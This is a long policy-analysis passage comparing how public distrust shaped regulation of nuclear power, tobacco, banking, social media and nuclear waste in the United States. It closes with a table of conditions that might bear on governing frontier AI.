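The recent loosening of nuclear regulation began with the ADVANCE Act of July 2024, a bipartisan law that the Senate passed by 88 votes to 2. The act cut some fees for developers of advanced reactors. It also required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power, a small step back towards the AEC's double role as promoter and regulator.

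President Trump went much further in May 2025. He ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, to reconsider its assumption that even tiny doses of radiation carry some risk, and to finish rewriting its regulations within 18 months. A companion order allowed the Department of Energy, which promotes nuclear power, to approve test reactors without an NRC license. In June he dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson. NPR reported in January 2026 that the Department of Energy had cut hundreds of pages from its own reactor safety rules and shared the new version with companies before the public saw it.

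The FDA's history shows that a regulator can make decisions faster without making them weaker, and some of the NRC's procedures were slow without an obvious gain in safety. But the FDA became faster by hiring reviewers, while the order to the NRC called for staff cuts. Firing a commissioner also threatens the independence that Congress gave the NRC in 1974. Any effect on safety will take years to appear in accident records.

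On this evidence, strict oversight of an unpopular industry can last for decades. Nuclear power was strictly regulated for about 45 years, and drug companies have been for more than 60, although the FDA recently lost an estimated 15% of its staff. The nuclear rules loosened once fear had faded and powerful customers, including AI companies, wanted the electricity. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the power from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island so that its owner could restart it. The reactor had closed in 2019 because it was losing money.

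## Rules shaped or weakened by the industry: tobacco and banking

Tobacco brands are the most distrusted in Morning Consult's ranking, yet American cigarette companies, unlike drug companies, never had to prove their product safe before selling it. Congress gave the FDA authority over cigarettes only in 2009, and the largest cigarette company supported the law. Banks lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis, and Congress passed a tough law two years later. But the law left most of the details to regulators, who heard far more from the banks than from anyone else.

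### How tobacco companies lost their standing

In 1954 the leading cigarette companies promised in newspaper advertisements to put their customers' health above every other consideration. For the next 40 years they denied that anyone had proved smoking harmful, and they beat or outlasted nearly everyone who sued them. Juries tended to blame smokers for choosing to smoke.

On 14 April 1994, the heads of the seven largest tobacco companies told a House subcommittee under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Within weeks, newspapers reported on documents that a paralegal had copied from one of the seven, Brown & Williamson. In 1963 its top lawyer had written that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug".

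That May, Mississippi sued the industry for the cost of treating sick smokers. The companies' best defense had been that smokers chose to smoke, but that argument didn't work against a state. Other states followed, and their lawsuits made public millions more pages of internal documents.

In June 1997 the tobacco companies offered to pay $368.5 billion over 25 years and accept FDA regulation if Congress protected them from class actions and punitive damages. Public health leaders objected to the protection. A Senate bill raised the payment to $516 billion and removed most of the protection, and the companies turned against it and advertised heavily until it failed in June 1998. Distrust of the industry helped to stop the legal protection, but the plan for FDA regulation was lost with the bill.

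### What the 1998 settlement gave the states

Five months later, the four largest companies settled with 46 states for about $206 billion over 25 years. The other four states had already settled separately. The companies gave up billboards, cartoon characters and branded merchandise, closed their main lobbying group and put their internal documents online. They also raised wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack almost immediately, so smokers paid much of the cost of the settlement.

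The yearly payments rise with inflation and fall with cigarette sales, so the states earn more if people keep smoking. Ignoring inflation, a state due $100 million loses about $29 million if national sales drop 30% below their 1997 level.

The settlement also gave states a reason to protect the big companies from cheaper rivals. Manufacturers that had not joined it could undercut those that had, so states passed laws requiring the nonparticipants to put money into escrow for each cigarette they sold. A state that failed to enforce its law risked losing part of its settlement payment. George Stigler expected industries to seek government help in keeping out competitors, and the big tobacco companies received such help through a settlement meant to punish them.

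In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict over "light" cigarettes. The company warned that the bond might make it miss a payment to the states. Attorneys general from more than 30 states, which had sued the industry a few years earlier, asked the court for a smaller bond.

The states still raised cigarette taxes sharply after 1998. Higher taxes reduce sales, but the extra tax on each pack more than makes up for the lost revenue. For example, if a state taxes 100 million packs at $1 each, then adds 50 cents and sales fall by 4%, its tax revenue rises from $100 million to $144 million. If a campaign to help people quit cut sales by the same 4%, revenue would fall to $96 million, before the cost of the campaign. The states' spending was consistent with this incentive. The Government Accountability Office found that they put less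 than 4% of the settlement money into tobacco control between 2000 and 2005.

### Why Philip Morris supported the 2009 law

The FDA tried to regulate cigarettes in 1996 on the grounds that they deliver a drug, but the Supreme Court rejected the attempt in 2000. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* explains that the agency may approve a drug only if it is safe and effective. Cigarettes don't meet that standard, so the FDA would have had to ban them, and the Court concluded that Congress had never intended a ban.

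Congress therefore had to write a separate standard for tobacco. In 2001 Philip Morris published a paper supporting such a law, as long as it did not let the FDA ban cigarettes. The bill came out of long negotiations between public health groups and the company, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products*. The Senate passed the bill 79 to 17, and it became law in June 2009.

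The law let the FDA inspect factories, restrict advertising and order companies to remove harmful ingredients. A company needed the agency's approval to sell a new kind of cigarette or to claim that one was less harmful. But the FDA could not ban cigarettes or reduce their nicotine to zero.

Philip Morris had about half the American market. Its rivals R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, with about 38% between them, opposed the bill. The Congressional Research Service suggests they feared that limits on advertising would lock in Philip Morris's lead, because smokers who see few advertisements tend to buy the brand they already know. Ten years later, Philip Morris still had about half the market, but it is unclear whether the company would have lost market share without the law.

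### Whether the tobacco law was capture

Democracy Now! reported in 2009 that some public health professionals thought Philip Morris had largely shaped the law. According to *FDA regulation of tobacco legislation*, an entry in the advocacy wiki SourceWatch, the company's lobbyists were giving members of Congress summaries of the bill before its sponsors introduced it in 2007. But ACS CAN, the American Cancer Society's lobbying arm, said the bill would save lives.

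Carpenter and Moss's test is whether the industry caused policy to shift away from the public interest. The public interest is fairly clear here, because the law requires the FDA to protect the health of the population as a whole. The menthol clause comes closest to meeting the rest of the test. The law banned all added flavors in cigarettes except menthol. Menthol cigarettes made up more than a quarter of a $70 billion market, and over three-quarters of Black smokers chose them. The Congressional Research Service reported that many observers saw the exemption as a concession made to win Philip Morris's support.

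It is less certain that the bargain hurt the public. If the bill would have failed without Philip Morris's support, the choice was between a law that exempted menthol and no law. The large majority in the Senate suggests that the sponsors had votes to spare, but they won those votes with the company on their side. The exemption also helped Lorillard, which opposed the bill and made Newport, the best-selling menthol brand.

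Another clause let companies sell a new product during the law's first 21 months merely by claiming that it was substantially equivalent to an existing one. Congress added the clause because the industry reasonably worried that the FDA would take time to set up its program. But companies filed more than 3,000 such claims before the deadline, and many of the products stayed on sale for years while the agency worked through the backlog.

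The 2009 tobacco law as a whole is a poor example of capture, because the industry lost one of its main demands. Earlier bills would have stopped the FDA from making cigarettes unacceptable to adult smokers, but the 2009 law had no such limit. The law was at most a case of weak capture, since it still left the public better off.

Smoking fell faster after the 2009 law than before it. About 24% of adults smoked in 1998, 21% in 2009 and under 12% in 2022, so the yearly decline rose from about 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points. But Congress also raised the federal cigarette tax by 62 cents a pack in April 2009, and millions of people later switched to e-cigarettes, so it is unclear how much of the decline the FDA's new powers caused.

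### The Goldman Sachs hearings

Philip Morris won its concessions while Congress was still writing the law. Banks had less bargaining power in the spring of 2010, when Senate Republicans were using a filibuster to block debate on the bill that became the Dodd-Frank Act.

On 27 April, Senator Carl Levin's subcommittee questioned Goldman Sachs executives for almost 11 hours (PBS NewsHour, *Live-blogging the Goldman Hearing*, 2010). His staff had gone through some two million of the bank's emails, which showed that Goldman had sold clients packages of risky mortgage debt while expecting the market to fall. An executive had called one of these packages a "shitty deal". When Levin asked the chief financial officer how he felt about that, he replied that it was unfortunate to have it in an email. Culpepper told Grossmann that Republican opposition collapsed within days because nobody wanted to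 defend Goldman Sachs on television.

The timing only partly supports him. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Dodd Statement on Another Disappointing Day* (2010), Senator Chris Dodd, the bill's sponsor, used the hearing to attack the filibuster. Republicans still blocked the bill for the third time the day after the hearing, when it got 56 of the 60 votes it needed. They gave way that evening, according to Roll Call's *Financial Reform Debate to Begin After GOP Relents* (2010).

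Republicans had also won a concession. WBUR's *GOP Poised To Abandon Stall Of Banking Bill* (2010) reported that their negotiator, Senator Richard Shelby, had received assurances that Democrats would change the bill to rule out bailouts. Dye (2010), in *Senate GOP Relents On Finance Bill Filibuster*, attributed the end of the filibuster to a deal on money for winding up failed banks. Hennigan (2010), in *US Financial Reform*, had described Republicans as retreating six days before the hearing, after the Securities and Exchange Commission charged Goldman with fraud.

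The hearing probably sped up a retreat that had already begun. It won few Republicans over to the bill, and only three of their senators voted for the final version in July. But the scandal did affect the law's contents. A procedural ruling in May kept Levin and Senator Jeff Merkley's amendment on banks' trading and conflicts of interest from a vote, but negotiators later put a version of it into the act.

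In a 2016 survey experiment, people who read an article about Goldman's chief executive, Lloyd Blankfein, became more supportive of regulating markets. Culpepper and Lee argue in *The Art of the Shitty Deal* that the hearings had made him and his bank the face of finance. The experiment shows that the story could change public opinion, but it took place six years after the vote and doesn't show that the story influenced any senators.

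### Who lobbied on the Volcker Rule

Dodd-Frank required more than 20 agencies to write nearly 400 rules (Rose and Walker 2013, *Dodd-Frank Regulators, Cost-Benefit Analysis, and Agency Capture*). One of the most important was the Volcker Rule, which stops banks from trading with their own money for their own profit. Banks may still buy securities to sell to customers or to protect themselves against losses. A bank with a billion dollars of bonds could be holding them for any of these purposes, so the rule's effect depends largely on how regulators define each one.

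Krawiec, in *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"*, counted who met with five agencies about the rule between July 2010, when President Obama signed the act, and October 2011, when regulators proposed a draft.

| Who met the agencies | Meetings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Banks and other financial firms | 351 | 78.2% |
| Law firms representing the industry | 35 | 7.8% |
| Financial trade groups, lobbyists and advisers | 32 | 7.1% |
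| Public interest, labor, research and advocacy groups | 19 | 4.2% |
| Others, mainly Paul Volcker, two senators and their staffs | 12 | 2.7% |

The industry accounted for 93.1% of the meetings. JPMorgan Chase alone had 27, almost as many as the 31 for everyone in the last two rows combined. Law firms usually brought their clients, so the table may count some meetings twice, but excluding the law firms lowers the industry's share only to 92.5%.

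Some of the public was still interested. Regulators received about 8,000 comments before they began drafting, but 91% were copies of one form letter that advocacy groups had organized. Another 515 people wrote their own letters, which averaged 86 words, while the securities industry's main trade group sent 19,500 words. Many of the individual letters called the bankers criminals, and hardly any suggested how to define a forbidden trade. They showed strong distrust of the banks but gave the officials little they could use.

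Krawiec found that hedge funds asked for a narrow rule because they wanted banks to keep investing in their funds. Hedge funds compete with banks' trading desks and could have gained from a strict rule, so they might have provided better-informed opposition to the banks. Large institutional investors, whom the limits on conflicts of interest were supposed to protect, hardly took part.

Occupy the SEC, a group that grew out of the Occupy Wall Street protests, combined distrust with expertise. Its members included former finance professionals, whom few movements can recruit as volunteers. The Nation's *Occupying the SEC for a Stronger Volcker Rule* describes the group's detailed comment to regulators about loopholes in their proposal.

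This evidence shows what the banks wanted and how hard they tried to influence the rule but, as Krawiec acknowledges, not that they got what they wanted. It therefore doesn't meet the capture test's requirement of a shift in policy.

In a larger study, Carpenter et al. (2022) collected more than 260,000 comments on Dodd-Frank rules, identified over 6,000 organizations that had lobbied, and compared comments with the published rules. Agencies were more likely to adopt text from wealthier organizations' comments, according to The Regulatory Review's *When Money Talks, Agencies Listen*. Much of this advantage seemed to come from expertise. Each legal citation in a comment was associated with about 14 more of the comment's words appearing in the published rule.

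But an agency can repeat a bank's words to reject its argument, and sometimes the bank's lawyers are right. Federal courts had struck down several financial rules because the agencies had not weighed costs and benefits properly, so officials had good reason to answer a detailed letter carefully. In 2020 the political scientist Steven Rashin, who later worked with Carpenter on this research, found no clear link between a commenter's resources and its success in changing rules at the Securities and Exchange Commission. The evidence points to unequal influence, but the capture test also requires proof that the rules would have served the public better without the industry's changes.

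### The 2018 exemptions and Silicon Valley Bank

Dodd-Frank imposed extra safety rules on banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve keep stricter rules for banks above $100 billion. In 2019 the Fed relaxed many of those stricter rules in its "tailoring rule". Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which had $209 billion in assets by the end of 2022, was among the banks that benefited.

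Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023. It had put customers' deposits into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose, and 94% of its deposits were above the insurance limit. According to Times of Oman's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026), customers withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and the bank expected to lose another $100 billion or more the next day. Together, these amounts were about 80% of its deposits.

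Michael Barr, then the Fed's head of supervision, told senators that Silicon Valley Bank's (SVB's) failure was a textbook case of mismanagement, according to Fortune's *The key takeaways from the Senate’s bank failure hearing* (2023). His review that April also blamed the Fed. Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight* reported that SVB had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, and that supervisors had not acted with enough "force and urgency".

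Barr's review estimated that in February 2023 SVB had about 17% less in easily sold assets than the old rules would have required. Those rules would therefore have forced the bank to hold more of these assets or alerted supervisors to the problem. But no ordinary reserve could have covered withdrawals of 80% of deposits in two days, and even the old rules let a bank exclude from its capital any losses on bonds it planned to keep. The exemptions probably made the failure more likely without being enough to cause it.

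A second review, by the consulting firm Starling, reaches a different conclusion about supervision. It initially found, in September 2026, that Fed staff knew or should have known of the bank's weaknesses by March 2022, but that a long-standing fear of acting without certainty held them back. It found that neither the tailoring rule nor orders from the Fed's previous head of supervision caused the delay. Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says* describes the findings as clearing deregulation of a role in the collapse. That goes further than the finding about delay, because deregulation could still have contributed to the bank's shortage of safe assets.

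The people who commissioned or wrote the reviews had reputations at stake. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's current head of supervision, commissioned the new review and had voted for the tailoring rule (The American Prospect, 2026). Senators who objected wrote in a letter on the Senate Banking Committee website that both official reviews in 2023 had faulted that rule. But Fed staff wrote the first of those reviews, and the Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* calls it hurried and limited in scope. Starling's initial findings mainly reassess the earlier government reviews, according to *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026). They are therefore unlikely to end the argument.

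The exemptions meet more parts of the capture test than the Volcker Rule does, whichever review is right. The public has an interest in preventing bank failures that force the government to step in, and in 2023 the government had to guarantee all of SVB's deposits. Policy moved away from that interest and towards what mid-sized banks had asked for. In 2015, SVB's chief executive had urged Congress to raise the threshold, which is a record of both action and intent.

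Industry influence may not fully explain why the bill passed. Many senators also wanted to help small banks in their own states, and the bill passed with Democratic votes. Barney Frank, one of the two legislators the 2010 act is named after, agreed that the $50 billion threshold was too low. His agreement is weaker evidence, though, because by then he sat on the board of Signature Bank, which failed two days after SVB.

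### After the public stops watching

Both industries faced the most pressure when legislators had to vote in public, and less once officials were carrying out the law. Attention to banks faded more than distrust of them did. Gallup found that 41% of Americans had confidence in banks in 2007, before the crisis, and 23% did in 2010. When Congress loosened the rules in 2018, the figure was still only 30%.

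A new scandal can bring the attention back. In 2012 JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on trades by an employee known as the "London Whale". The bank had described the trades as protection against other losses. Regulators were still working on the Volcker Rule, and their draft allowed banks to make trades that offset the risks of a whole portfolio. Critics warned that banks could use this to hide almost any bet. The final version required banks to tie such trades to specific risks when it was adopted in December 2013. If regulators had finished on time, they would probably have adopted the looser wording.

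Tobacco had no comparable shock after 2009, and the FDA was slow to use its power over menthol. Its scientific advisers concluded in 2011 that removing menthol cigarettes would benefit public health. The agency proposed a ban in 2022, the Biden White House delayed it after intense lobbying, and the Trump administration withdrew it in January 2025. The industry was not solely responsible for the ban's failure, since some civil rights advocates also opposed it because they feared that police would target Black smokers.

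States did not have to wait, because the 2009 law had preserved their power to restrict tobacco sales. In 2020, California passed a ban on flavored tobacco, including menthol cigarettes. Tobacco companies forced a referendum on the ban, and about 63% of voters upheld it in 2022. The FRONTIER Act would not preserve states' power to make most rules on catastrophic AI risk.

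## Stalemate: social media and nuclear waste in the United States

The Cambridge Analytica scandal broke in March 2018. The following month, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, answered questions in Congress for two days, and members of both parties told him they were ready to regulate. Eight years later, Congress has passed neither a general privacy law nor a general safety law for social media.

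Nuclear waste policy has been stalled for much longer. In 1982, Congress passed a law requiring a permanent underground store for the waste, but the country still doesn't have one.

### What followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal

The European Union adopted two major laws in 2022. The Digital Markets Act limits how the largest platforms can treat competitors and business customers. The Digital Services Act requires those platforms to assess and reduce the risks they pose to society and to pay for a yearly independent audit, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide revenue. Culpepper told Grossmann that Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, used the scandal to push both laws through. But the scandal was four years old by then, and Europeans had another reason to act because, as Culpepper and colleagues point out, none of the dominant technology companies is European.

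In California, the property developer Alastair Mactaggart was already collecting signatures for a ballot measure on privacy. After the scandal, legislators expected voters to approve it, so they passed a privacy law in 2018, knowing they could amend it later. Companies soon lobbied to weaken the law. In 2020, Mactaggart put forward a second measure, more than 50 pages long, that legislators could strengthen but not weaken. About 56% of voters approved it.

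The industry then promoted weaker privacy laws in other states. Culpepper told Grossmann that Amazon wrote Virginia's law and that a legislator copied and pasted it into a bill. Twenty states now have privacy laws, and he considers California's by far the strongest.

The federal government punished Facebook without changing the law. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission fined the company $5 billion for privacy violations. In July 2022 a House committee approved a general privacy bill by 53 votes to 2, but Speaker Nancy Pelosi of California objected that it would weaken her state's protections, and the full House never voted on it. Another bipartisan attempt failed in 2024.

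### The Kids Online Safety Act

In 2021 a former Facebook employee, Frances Haugen, gave journalists and Congress the company's internal research on how Instagram affected teenagers. A few months later, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). It would have placed a "duty of care" on platforms, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent certain harms to minors. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024 as part of a larger package, but House leaders never put it to a vote, so it lapsed when that Congress ended.

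The House passed its own version, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, on 29 June 2026. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reports a vote of 267 to 117, 11 votes more than the two-thirds majority needed under a fast-track procedure. A week earlier, Blumenthal had called the revised House text "dead in the Senate", according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026).

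The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved KOSA on 5 August (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). The committee's package of bills would also require AI companies to offer "family accounts" that let parents manage their children's use of chatbots (Birnbaum, 2026, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*).

| | KOSA (Senate) | KIDS Act (House) |
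|---|---|---|
| What platforms would have to do | Exercise reasonable care to prevent harm to minors | Maintain reasonable policies and procedures to address harm |
| Harms the bill lists | Eating disorders, compulsive use, depression and anxiety, among others | Threats of violence, sexual exploitation, drugs, gambling and financial deception |
| Progress by late 2026 | Unanimous committee approval | Passed the House |

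Just before the election recess, Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass KOSA by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked it, according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026). KOSA had 76 co-sponsors, more than enough to end a filibuster, so Paul could only have delayed an ordinary vote. Even if the Senate had passed the bill, the House would have had to accept the duty of care.

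In late November, *‘Parents Are Saying, Help Us!’* (Camp, 2026) was still reporting appeals for Congress to act. Both bills will lapse in early January unless the two chambers agree on a text.

### Why Congress has not agreed

Lobbying may be one cause of the stalemate. Facebook's parent company, Meta, spends more than $20 million a year on federal lobbying, and the trade group NetChoice objects to both bills. But 91 senators still voted for KOSA in 2024, and some technology companies, including Microsoft and Snap, endorsed it. Lobbying probably matters more when a bill can die without anyone voting against it, as KOSA did in the House.

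Free-speech law is a more serious obstacle. In 2024 the Supreme Court indicated that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about which posts to show. *Rand Paul was right to block the Senate's attempt* (Ibrahim, 2026) argues that a duty of care could push platforms to suppress lawful speech. For example, a company that could be penalized when a teenager's eating disorder gets worse may find it easiest to remove every discussion of eating disorders, including advice on recovery.

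The House bill's weaker standard has not satisfied free-speech groups either. An analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, warned in an online post quoted by Roll Call that the bill could in practice push platforms to check users' ages, probably with identity documents or face scans. Common Dreams' *Senate Panel Advances Kids Online Safety Package Despite Civil Liberties Concerns* (2026) describes similar objections to the Senate package. But these objections can't explain the whole stalemate, because Congress hasn't passed a privacy law either, and a privacy law raises fewer free-speech problems.

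The parties' disagreement about what the harm was explains more about the years just after 2018. Many Democrats complained that platforms left up too much false or hateful material, while many Republicans complained that they removed too much conservative speech, so a content rule that satisfied one party would have annoyed the other.

By 2026 the dispute over children's safety was mainly between the two chambers. Blackburn and her Democratic allies in the Senate opposed a House bill that a Republican committee chairman, Brett Guthrie, and the committee's senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, had negotiated. The chambers still disagreed about which harms to list. The House list is mostly things other people do to children through a platform, while the Senate list includes harms that the platform's own design may cause.

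An earlier version of the House bill would have overridden more state laws, but Guthrie and Pallone changed it to let states adopt stricter rules, including a duty of care. The senators still rejected it. Preemption had helped defeat the 2022 privacy bill, but removing most of it was not enough to pass this one. Preemption could also return. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) reported that Blackburn had been working with the White House on a package that would combine KOSA with preemption of some state AI laws.

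Another explanation, which the political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen proposed in *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (2020), is that politicians defer to large platforms mainly because consumers depend on them, and less because of lobbying or donations. A politician who threatens a popular service risks angering the people who use it. Uber exploited this in 2015, when New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, wanted to limit its growth. The company added a "de Blasio" feature to its app that showed customers how long they might have to wait under his plan, and the city backed down.

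Culpepper and Thelen expected this protection to weaken when an event makes people think as citizens and not only as consumers. The Cambridge Analytica scandal is a plausible example, because people could enjoy using Facebook and still object to what it had done with their data.

The TikTok law gives their theory mixed support. In 2024 TikTok urged its users to call Congress, and thousands did, but Congress still voted by large majorities to ban the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. President Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement. Users' loyalty did not prevent the law, though it may have made the president less willing to enforce it. Loyalty explains less about KOSA, which would not take an app away from anyone and would protect people mostly too young to vote.

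On this evidence, the dispute over the duty of care best explains why Congress was still deadlocked in 2026. The dispute is hard to settle partly because of free-speech law, and lobbying probably helps to prolong it. At a June press conference covered by Roll Call, Blumenthal said he feared that industry lobbyists could exploit confusion between the two chambers' bills.

### Juries instead of Congress

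While Congress debated, thousands of families, school districts and states sued social media companies. Section 230, a 1996 law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the plaintiffs focused on the companies' own conduct, such as misleading statements about safety and features that keep children scrolling. Families suing over AI chatbots also base many of their claims on product design.

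Two juries ruled against the companies in March 2026. In New Mexico, a jury found that Meta had misled the public about children's safety on its platforms and imposed $375 million in penalties. In Los Angeles, a jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in the case of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child, and awarded her $6 million. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial.

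A much larger case followed in August, when 29 states took Meta to trial in a federal court in Oakland. The head of Instagram had begun to testify, and the jury was expecting to hear from Zuckerberg, when Meta settled. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, reported that the deal covers 47 states. Meta agreed to:

- put a "hard cap" on the time children can spend on Instagram and Facebook each day;
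- stop sending them push notifications during school hours;
- introduce stronger age checks and parental controls;
- limit "like" counts and restrict harmful material about eating disorders and self-harm.

The payment is about 8% of Meta's 2025 revenue, or one month's worth. The states had sought around $200 billion, according to AP's *Meta Reaches $17B Settlement With States Over Teen Social Media Addiction* (2026). The final sum could be lower, since News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) describes $17.1 billion as a maximum.

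The settlement deals with several of the harms on KOSA's list, including compulsive use, without an act of Congress. But it binds only Meta, so a teenager who reaches Instagram's daily limit can open TikTok. That helps explain why advocates in Connecticut still wanted KOSA after their state had settled (Hagen, 2026, *After settlement, CT mom pushes Congress to take up online safety*).

The lawsuits have also changed the argument in Congress. ABC News' *The US lags other countries in social media restrictions for kids* (2026) says the jury verdicts added momentum to the campaign for legislation. But the verdicts also gave campaigners something to lose. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington, claimed that the House bill would let companies get cases like these thrown out of court. Pallone maintained that states could keep and enforce stronger laws. If Cantwell is right, the House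 bill could leave families worse off than no new law, and people who distrust the companies have good reason to hold out for a stronger bill.

### Yucca Mountain

Used nuclear fuel stays dangerously radioactive for many thousands of years. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 required the Department of Energy to find sites for deep underground repositories and to start taking fuel from power companies by the end of January 1998. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) would decide whether to license a repository. Customers of nuclear power companies would pay for the repositories through a fee of a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour.

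Congress wanted the search for a nuclear waste repository to look fair, so it called for several candidate sites and a second repository, which most people expected to be in the East. In 1986 the Department of Energy chose three western finalists, in Nevada, Texas and Washington state, and suspended the search for a second site. The department had ranked the Washington site, Hanford, last of five candidates in its own analysis.

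In December 1987 Congress ended the competition by telling the department to study only Yucca Mountain, about 100 miles northwest of Las Vegas. Nevadans still call the law the "Screw Nevada bill". Texas and Washington had members in the House leadership, while Nevada had two representatives and two junior senators.

Nevada fought the Yucca Mountain project for decades by refusing permits, suing federal agencies and lobbying. Its governor vetoed the site in 2002, as a 1982 federal law allowed, but Congress overrode him. The Department of Energy applied for a license in 2008. By then Nevada senator Harry Reid had become the Senate majority leader. He worked to cut the project's funding, and the Obama administration moved to withdraw the application in 2010.

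The program had cost about $15 billion by then. After a court ordered the NRC to continue its review with its remaining money, the commission's staff concluded that the design would meet the safety requirements for the period after the repository closed. They still advised against allowing construction, partly because the department did not control the necessary land and water. The staff's conclusion doesn't prove that the site was safe, because the licensing judges never ruled on most of Nevada's more than 200 objections.

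### Distrust of the Department of Energy

In 1991 Paul Slovic, James Flynn and Mark Layman published a study in Science on why people opposed the repository. Interviewers asked people in Nevada, in neighboring areas and across the country what came to mind when they thought of an underground nuclear waste repository. Most answers concerned danger, death or pollution, and very few were positive. Technical experts, by contrast, generally thought the risks were small.

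Slovic and colleagues did not think better public information would close this gap, because the Department of Energy's safety studies could only reassure people who believed the department. The department had badly mishandled radioactive waste at its weapons plants. Nevadans also remembered that one of its predecessors, the Atomic Energy Commission, had exploded about 100 nuclear weapons above ground in their state while telling people nearby that they were safe. Slovic and colleagues concluded that the distrust could not "be erased quickly or easily".

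Nevada's nuclear waste office funded the research, and the state had an interest in the result. The surveys also can't show how much of the opposition came from distrust, how much from resentment of Congress's 1987 decision, and how much from the wish to live far from nuclear waste. These motives reinforced one another, since the decision had given Nevadans new evidence that the process was unfair.

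Distrust of the Department of Energy doesn't always prevent it from opening a nuclear waste repository. Since 1999 the department has buried waste from nuclear weapons production in salt beds near Carlsbad, New Mexico. Many local people wanted the project, and for decades an independent group of scientists, paid by the department, checked the department's work for the state. The waste there is less radioactive than used reactor fuel, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that local consent and an independent check can partly make up for a bad reputation.

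Without Yucca Mountain, the country's roughly 90,000 metric tons of used fuel remain in pools and in steel and concrete casks at more than 70 sites. The casks have a good safety record, but someone has to guard and maintain them, and they were never meant to replace a repository. People opposed Yucca Mountain because they feared radioactive waste, and their opposition helped keep the waste closer to many more people.

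In 2012 a presidential commission recommended a process based on local consent and a new organization to take over waste disposal from the Department of Energy. Congress has not created that organization.

### Two kinds of stalemate

The social media stalemate is mainly a disagreement about the remedy. Most legislators agree that Congress should protect children online, but the two chambers want different rules. Another scandal might make legislators more eager to act without helping them agree on a bill.

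Congress chose Yucca Mountain as the site for a nuclear waste repository and confirmed its choice in 2002. The 1982 law is still in force, but the repository has not been built. Distrust of the agency in charge helped Nevada block a measure that was meant to make people safer. More legislation of the same kind would not have solved that problem, but a different operator, or a real power for Nevada to refuse the site, might have.

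One way to tell the two problems apart is to ask whether opponents would accept the same plan if someone else ran it. Changing who enforces KOSA would not give House leaders a reason to accept the duty of care, but it might reassure some of the bill's other critics. The 2024 version relied on the FTC to enforce the duty of care, and some civil liberties and LGBTQ groups feared that officials hostile to certain speech would treat that speech as harmful to children. So distrust of the enforcer can add to a stalemate that is mostly about the content of the rules.

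Courts could do more about social media than about nuclear waste. Meta controls its own apps, so the threat of a verdict could make it change them. When the Department of Energy missed its 1998 deadline to start taking their spent fuel, power companies sued and have since won more than $10 billion of taxpayers' money. Judges could award the companies money for storing the fuel but could not provide a repository.

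## Which conditions separate the outcomes, and which hold for frontier AI

Drug companies, reactor owners, cigarette makers, banks, social media platforms and the agency in charge of nuclear waste all lost much of the public's trust, but only drug companies and reactor owners came under strict oversight. Six conditions might explain the difference. The table scores each industry for the years when Congress was deciding its main rules and officials were first enforcing them.

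| Industry and outcome | Visible harm with a clear culprit | Proposal ready beforehand | Regulator more trusted than the firms | Expertise outside the industry | Attention that lasts into enforcement | Government dependence on the industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines: strict oversight | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Low |
| Nuclear power: strict oversight | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Medium |
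| Tobacco: industry helped shape the rules | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | Partly | High |
| Banking: Congress later weakened the rules | Yes | Partly | Unclear | Little | No | High |
| Social media: stalemate | Partly | Partly | Unclear | Some | No federal law to enforce | Medium |
| Nuclear waste: stalemate | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, in Nevada | Low |

Some of these scores are debatable. Three Mile Island had a clear culprit but released little radiation, so nuclear power gets a "partly" for visible harm. For nuclear waste, the public distrusted the Department of Energy, which ran the program but did not license it.

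A visible harm and a ready proposal help to explain why Congress acts, but not how strict the resulting regulation is. Tobacco had more of both than nuclear power did, yet it was regulated less strictly. The main difference is that after Congress acted, people kept watching medicines and nuclear power, and the government depended less on those industries' success than on that of tobacco and banking. The states relied on tobacco payments, and the whole economy relied on banks.

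None of the conditions fits every case. These are the cases that count most against each one:

- **Visible harm:** banking. The 2008 crisis hurt millions of people and Goldman Sachs became the face of it, but Congress loosened the rules within eight years of passing them.
- **A ready proposal:** nuclear waste. The country has had a law since 1982 and still has no repository.
- **A trusted regulator:** nuclear power. When the Atomic Energy Commission lost its credibility, Congress replaced it and safety rules became stricter.
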